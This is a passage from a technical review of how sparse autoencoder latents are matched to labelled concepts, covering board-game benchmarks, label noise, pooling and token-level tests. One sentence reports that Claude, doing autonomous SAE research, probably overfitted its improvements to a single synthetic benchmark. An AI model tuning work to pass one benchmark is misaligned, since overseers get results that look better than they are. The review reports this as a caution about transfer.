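The SAEs did far better on the trained models than on models with random weights, so most of their score reflects something the models learned. The chess figures are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives the best SAE's scores for piece positions as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85, without explaining the difference.

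### How low coverage and good reconstruction can both hold

On average, the best latent for a chess concept is mediocre, yet the latents together recover most of the board. This happens when latents represent combinations of pieces. Suppose a dictionary has three latents, which fire on 400 positions as follows:

| Position | Number | Latent that fires |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 and pawn on e4 | 100 | A |
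| Knight on f3 only | 100 | B |
| Pawn on e4 only | 100 | C |
| Neither | 100 | none |

The knight is on f3 in 200 positions. Latents A and B each fire on half of these positions and never when the knight is elsewhere, so each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The same is true of A and C for the pawn on e4, so coverage is 0.67. Reconstruction is still perfect, because the knight is on f3 exactly when A or B fires, and the pawn is on e4 exactly when A or C fires. With more pieces there are more combinations, and each latent covers a smaller part of any one concept.

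Karvonen and colleagues found many real latents of this kind. In a forum post about the study, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen describes latent 172. When it is active at all, there is a 98% chance that a white knight is on f3 and a 79% chance that a black bishop is on g4. Above half its maximum activation, the chance that the bishop is on g4 rises to 98%, so the number of concepts that pass the 0.95 requirement depends on the activation cutoff. A commenter wondered whether the latent was tracking a particular opening.

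The two scores also weight concepts differently. Coverage gives a placement that almost never occurs the same weight as one that occurs in half of all games. Reconstruction depends on the pieces on the board, so common placements matter more. A dictionary that detects common placements well and rare ones badly will therefore do better on reconstruction than on coverage.

Coverage is sometimes higher than reconstruction. For the concept "the player to move can give check", the best latent had an F1 of 0.54, but reconstruction was only 0.27. A latent can have a decent F1 with a precision well below 0.95, and reconstruction doesn't use such a latent.

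### The precision requirement of 0.95

Karvonen calls the 0.95 threshold arbitrary, but the decision to require precision and not recall has a better justification. Earlier work on Othello looked for latents with both, and found them for only 33 of 192 possible square states. Studies of chess experts suggested requiring only precision. Experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces much better than random ones, and if a model also stores arrangements, its latents will be precise about individual squares without covering every position that has a given piece on a given square.

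High precision for each latent doesn't guarantee high precision for the reconstruction, because different latents can have false positives at different positions. Suppose five latents all fire on the same 95 positions with a concept, and each also fires on five positions without it, giving each a precision of 0.95. If no two latents share a false positive, the five together produce 95 true positives and 25 false positives, a precision of 0.79.

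Rarely active latents cause a similar problem. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which reuses the same tests on Othello, describes a minimum of ten positions for a latent to qualify. A latent that fires correctly ten times out of ten could still have a true precision as low as 0.74, at 95% confidence. Because reconstruction uses new games, such latents at least lower the final score rather than raise it.

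### One cutoff or many?

The original paper defines coverage in two slightly different ways. The formula picks the best cutoff separately for each concept. The text describes computing coverage at each cutoff and keeping the best result, which means one cutoff for all concepts. Suppose these are the best F1 scores for two concepts:

| | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
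| Concept 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Coverage is 0.65 with one cutoff for both and 0.75 with a separate cutoff for each. Separate cutoffs can never give a lower score than a shared one. Cao and colleagues, who ran the published test suite, write the formula with a shared cutoff, so the reported scores probably use one too. If so, they slightly understate what the best latents can do.

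The reconstruction formula has a more serious version of the same problem, since it uses the best cutoff for each test board, which would require knowing the answer. Karvonen's forum post instead describes computing the score at every cutoff and reporting the highest.

### Othello coverage may have a maximum of 0.67

According to Cao and colleagues, the test suite counts 192 Othello concepts, because each of the 64 squares can hold the player's disc, hold the opponent's disc or be empty. It ignores the empty squares but still divides by 192. Only 128 concepts can score above zero, so coverage can't exceed 0.67. Cao and colleagues leave their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues.

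If the published 0.52 has the same flaw, the average best F1 for the 128 disc concepts is 0.78. The paper lists only 128 concepts for Othello, so the flaw may not be present, but a rough check supports it. Over a full game, each player's discs cover about a quarter of the board on average. An always-on latent would therefore have an F1 of about 0.4 for a typical disc concept, and two thirds of that is 0.27, the score of the SAE on the untrained model. The probes' 0.99 can't include the same flaw, so the true gap between latents and probes in Othello may be less than half the gap in the table.

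### When the model lacks the concept, or something else predicts it

Exact labels describe the board, but the model may not represent everything that is true of the board. Karvonen and colleagues also tested strategic concepts in chess, chosen from their own knowledge of the game. Some of the results:

| Concept | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
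| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Even the probes do poorly on forks and pins, so the model may not represent these concepts linearly, or at all. If so, a low score for the best latent is not evidence against the SAE.

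The last column shows that some high scores mean little. The latent for having a queen scores 0.96, but the best latent from an untrained model scores 0.93. The latent for being able to give check would pass an F1 threshold of 0.5, although training the model improved the score by only 0.02. A latent that was always active would score 0.52 if the concept were present in 35% of positions. The en passant latent is far more convincing, because the concept is rare and the untrained model has no similar latent.

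The perfect score for check has a different weakness. Chess transcripts mark a check with a plus sign, so a latent that responds to the plus sign will match the concept exactly. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when researchers removed the sign from transcripts in which White was in check, almost none of the latents that had predicted check so well activated.

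The model's behaviour also changed, with an almost 40% chance that it would ignore the check and predict an illegal move. Setting these latents to high values made the model much more likely to move the king. The latents therefore seem to carry the model's information about check. Even exact labels can't reveal that this information comes largely from the plus sign rather than the arrangement of the pieces.

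Position in the transcript can also be a misleading cue. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a latent that only tracks how far the game has gone can predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left out pieces on their starting squares. Including these pieces raised the reconstruction score of an SAE on the model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, from 0.01 to 0.52.

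### Comparing SAEs with the board-game scores

The scores can reveal differences that standard measures miss. SAEs with 8,192 latents had higher coverage than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were equal on sparsity and on how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations. Some of the improvement could be due to chance, since Klotz and colleagues found that larger SAEs score better even when untrained.

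The type of SAE also matters. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello, all with 8,192 latents and an L0 between 184 and 260. The SAEs' reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Because the labels were the same and the L0 was similar, a difference this large must come mainly from the SAEs' design and training.

Other researchers have used the chess concepts. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same 768 piece positions and idea of coverage. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other SAE types on both scores when L0 was at most 150, and somewhat worse above that.

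On the synthetic benchmark, by contrast, Matryoshka SAEs were clearly the best of the original five. One possible reason is that two thirds of the synthetic features belong to a hierarchy, which suits an SAE that learns general features first, whereas "knight on f3" is not a special case of any other concept on the list. The best type of SAE may therefore depend on the set of exact labels.

### How far the results apply to language models

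With synthetic data, researchers know both the labels and the features that make up the activations, while with board games they know only the labels. Karvonen points out that an SAE that faithfully captured the model's own features might still have coverage well below 1, because those features might be arrangements of pieces. For language models, researchers usually know neither the labels nor the features, so a failed match could come from the labels, the choice of concept, the model or the SAE.

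Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on their benchmark has little hope with a real language model, because the benchmark guarantees that every feature is a direction. The argument is reasonable, but it would be conclusive only if the synthetic data were easier in every way, and the overlap between its features may make it harder. They calculate that these features overlap more than trillions of random directions would in a large modern model. They chose this level of overlap to resemble a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows how many features such a model has or how correlated they are.

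The general patterns are more likely than the scores to carry over to language models. The trade-off between precision and recall and the advantage of probes over single latents both appear there too, but an F1 of 0.88 or 0.97 depends on the benchmark's mix of common and rare features. Improvements tuned to the benchmark may not transfer either. According to *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude probably overfitted its changes to this one synthetic model, and the second encoder pass seems to break on language models at the setting that worked best on the synthetic one.

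## Evidence from corrupted labels and unbalanced classes

Outside board games and synthetic data, labels come from people, keyword rules or databases, and some are wrong. Wrong labels usually lower a latent's score, even if the latent tracks the concept perfectly. When the errors are random, simple arithmetic gives the expected drop. Researchers have also deliberately corrupted correct labels to test which scores change and whether SAEs help when labels are poor.

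### Missing positive labels

Suppose labellers overlook a random share m of the examples that carry a concept. The latent is on for the same share of the positives that remain, so its expected recall doesn't change. But a share m of its true positives now count as false positives, so

measured precision = (1 − m) × true precision

If half the labels are missing, a perfect latent has a measured precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

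| Share of labels missing | F1 of a perfect latent | F1 of a latent with precision 0.9 and recall 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Even a perfect latent falls below an F1 threshold of 0.8 if more than a third of the labels are missing, and below 0.5 if more than two thirds are missing.

Missing labels hurt broad latents more than narrow ones, so they can also change which latent ranks first. For example, with complete labels, a broad latent with precision 0.55 and recall 1 has an F1 of 0.71, and a narrow one with precision 1 and recall 0.5 has an F1 of 0.67. With half the labels missing, the broad latent's F1 falls to 0.43 and the narrow latent's to 0.50. This happens because deleting labels reduces the true positives and the concept count in the same proportion but doesn't change the firing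 count, which makes up more of F1's denominator when the latent is broad.

### False positive labels

The opposite error is to label an example positive when it lacks the concept. Suppose this happens at random to a share e of the negatives, and the concept's prevalence is p. A perfect latent keeps its precision of 1, but its measured recall falls to p / (p + (1 − p)e). The results below are for e = 1% and 100,000 tokens.

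| Prevalence | Correct positive labels | False positive labels | Measured recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 500 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 999 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

If the labeller missed 1% of the positives, the same latent's F1 would fall by only 0.005 at any prevalence. For rare concepts, then, missing some positives lowers F1 less than adding a few false ones.

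Human raters can make far more errors than this. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used five neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 with clear concepts, such as lizards. Nine paid online raters labeled each of 300 images, and their answers differed from the dataset's own labels 13% of the time.

If such errors fell at random on a concept present in 1% of images, one rater would produce 12,870 false positive labels and 870 correct ones per 100,000 images. Against these labels, a perfect latent would have an F1 of 0.12. A majority vote among three independent raters would raise this to 0.29, and a vote among nine to 0.87. Adding real raters would probably help less, because they tend to mislabel the same ambiguous images.

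A majority vote also doesn't account for how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to combine the votes with the raters' error rate and a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, an image with two "yes" votes out of three has only a 6% chance of containing the concept, and an image with three has a 75% chance. Using these probabilities as labels cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy to about a fifth.

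### Errors that follow the latent

Labelling errors can also raise a latent's score if they coincide with the latent's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 tokens carry a concept and a latent fires on 600 of them and on nothing else, so its recall is 0.6. If the labellers overlook the other 400, its measured recall rises to 1.

| Where the labels are missing | True positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
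| Nowhere (complete labels) | 600 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| At random | 360 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only where the latent is off | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only where the latent is on | 200 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the same number of missing labels, the latent's F1 can range from 0.33 to 1.00. A misleading perfect score is a risk when the labels and the latent depend on the same cue. For example, if a keyword search for "insulin" supplies the labels for "text about diabetes", a latent that responds only to the word "insulin" will match the labels perfectly but miss every text about diabetes that doesn't contain the word.

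Searching thousands of latents for the highest F1 makes this worse, because latents that reproduce the labellers' mistakes score higher. Testing on fresh examples doesn't help if their labels come from the same labellers or rule.

### Correcting the score

Biologists and search engineers often have a list of known positives and a large pool of examples that nobody has checked. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how to handle this if every positive has the same chance c of carrying a label. An example's chance of being labelled is then c times its chance of being positive. For a latent, this means that

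true precision = measured precision / c

Here c equals 1 − m. If c is 0.5, a latent with a measured precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.7 has a true precision of 0.9, and its true F1 is 0.79 rather than the measured 0.55.

Elkan and Noto estimate c by training a classifier to predict which examples are labelled, then averaging its predicted probabilities over held-out labelled examples. These examples are all positive, so each should have a predicted probability of c. On artificial data in which 20% of the positives were labelled, averaging over 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193.

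The method assumes that the classifier can recognise a positive with certainty. If it can't, its probabilities for some real positives will be too low, so the estimate of c will be too low and the corrected precision too high. The method also assumes that labels are missing at random, which matters even more. When labels are missing only where the latent is off, as in the example above, dividing the measured precision of 1.00 by a c of 0.6 gives 1.67, which is impossible because precision can't exceed 1.

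Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also allow for false positive labels. Let β be the share of true positives among the labelled examples and α their share among the unlabelled ones. If the latent fires on a share g of the labelled examples and a share h of the unlabelled ones, then

recall = ((1 − α)g − (1 − β)h) / (β − α)

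false-positive rate = (βh − αg) / (β − α)

precision = α × recall / h

The precision given by the formulas applies to data like the unlabelled sample. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled examples, β is 0.9 and α is 0.05, and the latent fires on 72.1% of the labelled examples and 4.95% of the unlabelled ones. Treating every unlabelled example as a negative gives a precision of 0.62, a recall of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.67. The formulas give a precision of 0.81 and a recall and F1 of 0.80.

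These corrections depend on accurate values of α and β. Jain and colleagues tested them on twelve public datasets by hiding labels and then recovering the AUC. On a dataset of bank customers with no false positive labels, the uncorrected AUC was off by 0.042. Using the true α and β reduced the error to 0.007, but estimating them from the data increased it to about 0.09 or more, depending on the method. When a quarter of the positive labels were false, the uncorrected error was 0.140, and even correcting with estimated values reduced it.

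The assumption behind both methods fails when labellers catch mostly the obvious cases. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for such data either need an estimate of each positive's chance of being labelled or make restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose.

Relabelling some examples by hand avoids the problem. Suppose a latent has 450 true positives and 550 apparent false positives, and a careful check of a random 100 of these false positives finds that 40 carry the concept. Then about 220 of the 550 are correct, and precision rises from 0.45 to 0.67. Such checks can find many missed positives. Elkan and Noto's earlier manual work had identified 348 positives among 4,906 protein records that counted as unlabelled. The check should also include some of the apparent true positives, because otherwise it can only raise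 the score.

### Deleting and doubling labels to test the scores

When the labels are wrong, a falling score is a nuisance. When the labels are right but describe the wrong concept, the score ought to fall. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues use this to test 18 metrics. They take a unit with a well-fitting concept and corrupt the labels in one of two ways:

- Deleting half the positive labels at random imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
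- Adding positive labels at random until there are twice as many imitates a concept that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to dogs.

They then record the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They do this in eight settings, using neurons from image classifiers and GPT-2 language models, and linear probes for bird features. None of these units are SAE latents. They also run both tests on simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

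Their precision and recall are swapped relative to the definitions here, as in their six-animal example. Their AUC and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) are also reversed, so their "inverse AUC" is the ordinary AUC of a latent used as a detector. The table uses this reference's terms.

| Metric | Falls after deletion | Falls after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
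| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, latent predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| AUC, concept predicts latent | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUPRC, latent predicts concept | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AUPRC, concept predicts latent | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Precision and recall behave as the noise formulas predict. Deleting labels halves precision and leaves recall the same on average, so recall falls for about half the units by chance. Doubling the labels halves recall and leaves precision the same on average. F1 responds to both changes because it combines precision and recall, and combining other pairs of metrics can also work. For example, the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passed both tests on the simulated units.

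Most of the cases that F1 missed come from one setting, the output neurons of an image classifier trained on the scene dataset Places365. F1 fell after label deletion for only 56.8% of these neurons, compared with an average of 99% across the other seven settings. One possible reason is that the cutoff left these neurons firing on very few images, since missing labels barely change the F1 of a very narrow detector.

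Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image classifier using real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, because random deletion and doubling may seem artificial. F1 fell for 91.8% of units when they substituted a subclass and for 99.8% when they substituted a superclass, close to the results from random deletion and doubling.

### Why rare concepts defeat AUC

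Class imbalance explains most of the failures. For a simulated perfect unit, either kind of corruption lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 at any prevalence. Deleting labels lowers accuracy by half the prevalence, which is 0.25 when half the examples contain the concept but only 0.0005 when one in a thousand does.

AUC has the same weakness. If the labelled examples are all correct, Jain and colleagues' formula for it reduces to

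measured AUC = (1 − α) × true AUC + α/2

where α is the share of hidden positives among the supposed negatives. With a prevalence of 0.001 and half the labels missing, α is about 0.0005, so a perfect latent's AUC falls from 1 to 0.99975. This insensitivity is an advantage if the labels are incomplete and a drawback if the concept is too narrow. Doubling the labels, on the other hand, lowers the same AUC to 0.75, because half the examples labelled positive now rank no higher than ordinary negatives.

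When concepts were present on more than 10% of the examples, nearly every metric changed under both kinds of corruption. More metrics passed on the bird features, each present on at least 5% of images, than on ImageNet, where each class covers 0.1% of images. Most SAE latents fire even more rarely, so AUC is a poor choice for deciding whether a latent matches a concept.

### Why the choice of examples matters

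Correlation reliably falls under both kinds of corruption, but only on a representative sample. To save labelling, researchers often score a unit on its most strongly activating inputs and a few random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, doubling the positive labels lowered correlation for only 60.3% of units, compared with 99.9% on the full data.

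The extra labels fall on inputs where the unit is off. If the concept is present on one input in a thousand, doubling its labels adds about one label per thousand inputs, so a random sample of 25 inputs will almost certainly contain no extra labels. The broad concept then looks as good as the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues list Templeton and colleagues' work among the studies that sampled this way.

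A researcher can sample unevenly without this bias by weighting each example by the inverse of its chance of selection. The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen and colleagues uses this weighting to estimate correlation. It picks images more often if the neuron is strongly active and SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates that the concept is present. This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth of the labels. Choosing images by the neuron's activation alone was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

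### Correlation and AUPRC against F1

A metric's score can change when labels are corrupted even if the metric is poor at finding the right concept. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose meaning is known, such as the output neuron for each class of an image classifier. They scored every unit against every concept with each metric and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking and chance is close to 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.88 and F1 scored 0.81.

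They suggest that the gap arises because reducing activations to on or off discards information, and because it is hard to find one cutoff that suits every unit. They used a shared quantile as the cutoff, so all units in a setting had the same firing rate.

The individual results suggest that the shared cutoff matters a lot. On the 1,000 equally common ImageNet classes, F1 scored 0.999 and correlation 1.000. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, such as groups of related animals, F1 fell to 0.88 and correlation to 0.94. On neurons trained to detect features of birds, F1 scored 0.64 and correlation 0.89. A single firing rate can't suit concepts that differ in prevalence, because F1 is capped whenever the firing rate is far from the prevalence. A separate cutoff for each pair might close much of the gap between F1 and correlation, but Oikarinen and colleagues did not test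 this.

AUPRC also beat F1, scoring 0.84, but only when the concept was used to predict the latent. This version still reduces activations to on or off, so keeping their full range can't explain its lead. Most of the lead came from three settings in which SigLIP supplied graded label estimates instead of yes/no labels.

The AUPRC relevant to a latent used as a detector scored only 0.69. Its score was almost perfect on the 1,000 ImageNet classes but fell to 0.11 when the broader categories were included, probably because AUPRC uses only the order of the activations. If a neuron for one breed of dog ranks every other dog just above all remaining images, it gets a high AUPRC for "dog" too, even if its activation on other dogs is tiny. Correlation also uses the size of the activations, so it is less prone to this error.

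This sensitivity can make correlation understate how well an SAE latent detects a concept. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the examples that carry a rare concept, but with varying strength. If its activations on those examples have a standard deviation equal to their mean, its correlation with the labels is only about 0.71, while its F1 at a cutoff of zero is 1. Correlation is better for testing whether a latent measures how strongly a concept is present, but F1 tests the simpler property of whether the latent detects it. Reporting both would show whether a low correlation comes from missed examples or from uneven strength.

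### Probes trained on noisy or unbalanced labels

If latents already stand for concepts, they might make it easier to learn a concept from corrupted labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no text datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or a named athlete plays basketball. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. They then picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

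These probes combine many latents and use labels to weight them, so the results are only indirect evidence about single-latent matching. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the model's full activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the metric was AUC.

In the class-imbalance experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positives across 19 values from 5% to 95%, using the same share in the training and test data. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE probes among the candidates and then without them. In the label-noise experiment, they flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, at 11 levels, and left the test labels unchanged. They then compared a 128-latent probe directly with logistic regression.

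The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any class ratio or noise level, and they did worse as the noise increased. With balanced classes and clean labels, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average result. The overall result was the same on Llama 3.1 8B, with TopK SAEs instead of JumpReLU ones.

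This is good evidence against using these SAEs to compensate for poor labels when training a classifier, but weaker evidence about matching latents to concepts. Randomly flipping a share e of the labels in a balanced dataset multiplies every latent's expected difference between the classes by 1 − 2e. With 30% of labels flipped, all the expected differences shrink to 40% of their true size, but the order of the latents stays the same. Random flips therefore make the choice of latents less certain without biasing it.

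The imbalance experiment is also weak evidence about the rare concepts that cause the most problems for F1, because its lowest prevalence was 5% and it measured AUC rather than F1.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the activation cutoff. They took each latent's maximum activation over all tokens in a text and counted the latent as on if that maximum exceeded 1. Probes trained on these on/off values did worse than probes trained on the original values, which agrees with Oikarinen and colleagues' view that binarizing loses information.

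### Single latents that disagree with the labels

One dataset in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. Latent 369585 in their largest SAE fires on ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. When they read the sentences labeled "grammatical" on which it fired, they found that many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority verdict, which differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, human judges had disagreed with 13% of CoLA's labels. Measured against the majority verdicts, the single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate overall. But on the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent did better than the 128-latent probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

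A plausible explanation is that a probe trained on wrong labels partly learns the errors, while a latent is trained without labels, which are used only to select it. The result may also make the latent look better than it is, because language models made the new judgments and could share mistakes with a latent that comes from a language model. Still, a latent's apparent false positives are worth reading before rejecting it for low precision. Logistic regression also helped find bad labels, so finding them doesn't require an SAE.

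A latent can also score well on correct labels without representing the concept. On a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the experiment used only the last token. Another latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on three datasets of news topics, apparently because it tracked text length. Correcting for label noise would not expose either match, because the labels contain no errors.

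Changing the texts can reveal such a weakness. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent detects the English words, but tests on English sentences alone can't show whether it detects those words or any mention of a living room.

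## Evidence from text datasets

Most text datasets label whole passages, such as news stories or prompts, but a latent activates on individual tokens. Researchers therefore have to combine a latent's activations across each passage into one number, a step called pooling, before they can score it. Pooling can determine whether the latent meets the threshold.

### How false positives add up across a passage

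Max pooling takes the latent's highest activation anywhere in the passage. At an activation cutoff of zero, the latent then counts as on if it fires on even one token. If it fires wrongly on a share e of tokens, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a passage of n tokens is

1 − (1 − e)^n

A latent that fires wrongly on 0.1% of tokens therefore fires at least once in 39% of 500-token passages that lack the concept. The table shows the effect on a latent with perfect recall when 10% of passages contain the concept.

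| Tokens per passage | False-positive rate for passages | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

On 2,000-token passages, the latent is hardly better than one that always fires, which would have an F1 of 0.18. To be wrong on only 1% of 500-token passages, it could fire wrongly on at most one token in 50,000.

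Real errors probably cluster, because a passage on a related subject can trigger several at once. They would therefore affect fewer passages than the formula predicts. Many are also weak activations, which a higher cutoff removes.

Max pooling raises recall and lowers precision because it counts a latent as active on a whole passage if the latent fires on any token. For example, if a latent fires independently on 1% of the tokens in passages that contain the concept, it will be active on about 99% of such passages that are 500 tokens long.

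### Mean, sum and last-token pooling

Mean pooling averages the latent's activations over the passage, which dilutes brief signals. A single activation of 8 in a 500-token passage gives a mean of 0.016, the same as 20 weak activations of 0.4. Summing the activations also gives these two cases the same score, and the sum tends to grow with passage length.

Checking only the last token of each text gives the latent one chance to fire wrongly, but this works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token. A latent that responds to the word "insulin" will miss a text about diabetes unless the word comes last.

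Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, avoid pooling by training an SAE on a single token per sentence. In models that generate text, this is the token just before the label. They choose each latent's cutoff without labels, by clustering its activations into "on" and "off". They also limit how often a latent can fire, which may hurt matches with common topics. They mainly measure precision, because recall requires labels for every concept.

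### Pooling in tests on harmful prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared max pooling with the last token on harmful and harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They trained logistic regressions on the pooled activations of all latents, so the results are only indirect evidence about single latents. Max pooling did better on the synthetic test sets, while the last token did better on a set they call "human".

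They are not sure why, and they present the work as preliminary. They suggest overfitting to the synthetic training data as a possible cause, because max pooling leaves about 100 times as many latents active per prompt. Overfitting could also affect a search for the best single latent, since latents that are active in more passages have more chances to match a small dataset by luck.

The synthetic data contained a misleading cue. One latent fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as asking for 2,000 words and italic headers. It was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, and most of its activity came from harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues added each of three such instructions to the end of 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. The problem came from the data rather than the SAE, because a classifier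 trained on the model's full activations made the same mistake.

The latent-based classifier did better on unfamiliar text. When the researchers translated prompts into other languages or encoded them in formats such as base64, it had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier trained on full activations.

They also trained small decision trees, which are easier to read. One simplified tree used three latents, for dangerous pathogens, airborne spread and keeping a pathogen viable. All its cutoffs were close to zero, so it mainly checked whether each latent had fired at all. These latents detect topics that accompany harmful requests, but a biology student could raise any one of those topics innocently. Matching a single latent to "harmful intent" may therefore fail even when the dictionary contains the relevant information.

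### Binarizing pooled activations

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed each latent's activations over all tokens and counted the latent as on if the sum exceeded 1. They trained logistic regressions on these on/off values to detect toxic language, unsafe requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training).

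Binarizing improved the results when every activation was summed, but could make them worse when only the 20 or 50 strongest latents on each token were kept first. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarizing hurt when they instead took each latent's maximum, with the same cutoff of 1. One possible reason for the difference is that sums depend more on passage length than maximums do, so binarizing sums removes more of that irrelevant influence along with the useful detail.

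A cutoff of 1 on summed activations can also be less strict than it looks. If a JumpReLU latent has a learned threshold above 1, a single firing anywhere exceeds the cutoff, and the arithmetic for 500-token passages applies in full.

In Gallifant and colleagues' tests on toxic language in several languages, classifiers trained on binarized latents performed almost the same as those trained on the model's full activations, although they conclude that latents perform better. With the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the average F1 over the two classes was 0.794 for latents and 0.792 for full activations at the best layer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using latents, because the latents covered every token while the full activations came only from the last one.

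The same experiments show how much a match can depend on the language of the dataset. Of the 20 latents most useful for detecting toxicity in each language, two languages often shared only about two to eight. Classifiers trained on English also had F1 scores 15–20% lower on Spanish, Russian and German than classifiers trained on those languages.

### Matching latents to single tokens

Pooling is unnecessary when the labels apply to tokens. An early example is the Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model. The latent was precise at high activations and less precise at low ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) report that several latents in a one-layer model responded to Arabic script. Each covered different cases of the definite article, which limits any one latent's recall.

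Researchers later began routinely searching for single latents with k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only k latents. With k = 1, the method finds the best latent for a concept and tests it as a detector. Researchers first applied it to neurons, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) credits Gao et al. (2024) with adapting it to SAEs.

The most detailed token-level test is the first-letter task in *A is for Absorption*. The concept is the letter that a token starts with, so the labels are exact. The experiment ran as follows:

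1. Give Gemma 2 2B a prompt that asks for the first letter of a token, such as "dog", after a few solved examples.
2. Record the model's activations at the token itself.
3. Train a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens, and keep the rest for testing.
4. For each letter, take the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe's.
5. Compare the latent with the probe on the test tokens.

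Choosing the latent by k = 1 probing instead gave nearly identical results. The researchers tested SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents at every layer, taken from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

No SAE's latents matched the probes' average F1. As on synthetic data, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. The narrower SAEs produced better detectors than the wider ones.

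These averages hide differences between letters. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0, while for some others it peaked at an L0 of around 30–50. This would be expected from the ceiling on F1, because a lower L0 reduces the average firing rate and so suits rarer concepts.

### Why a latent for S misses "short"

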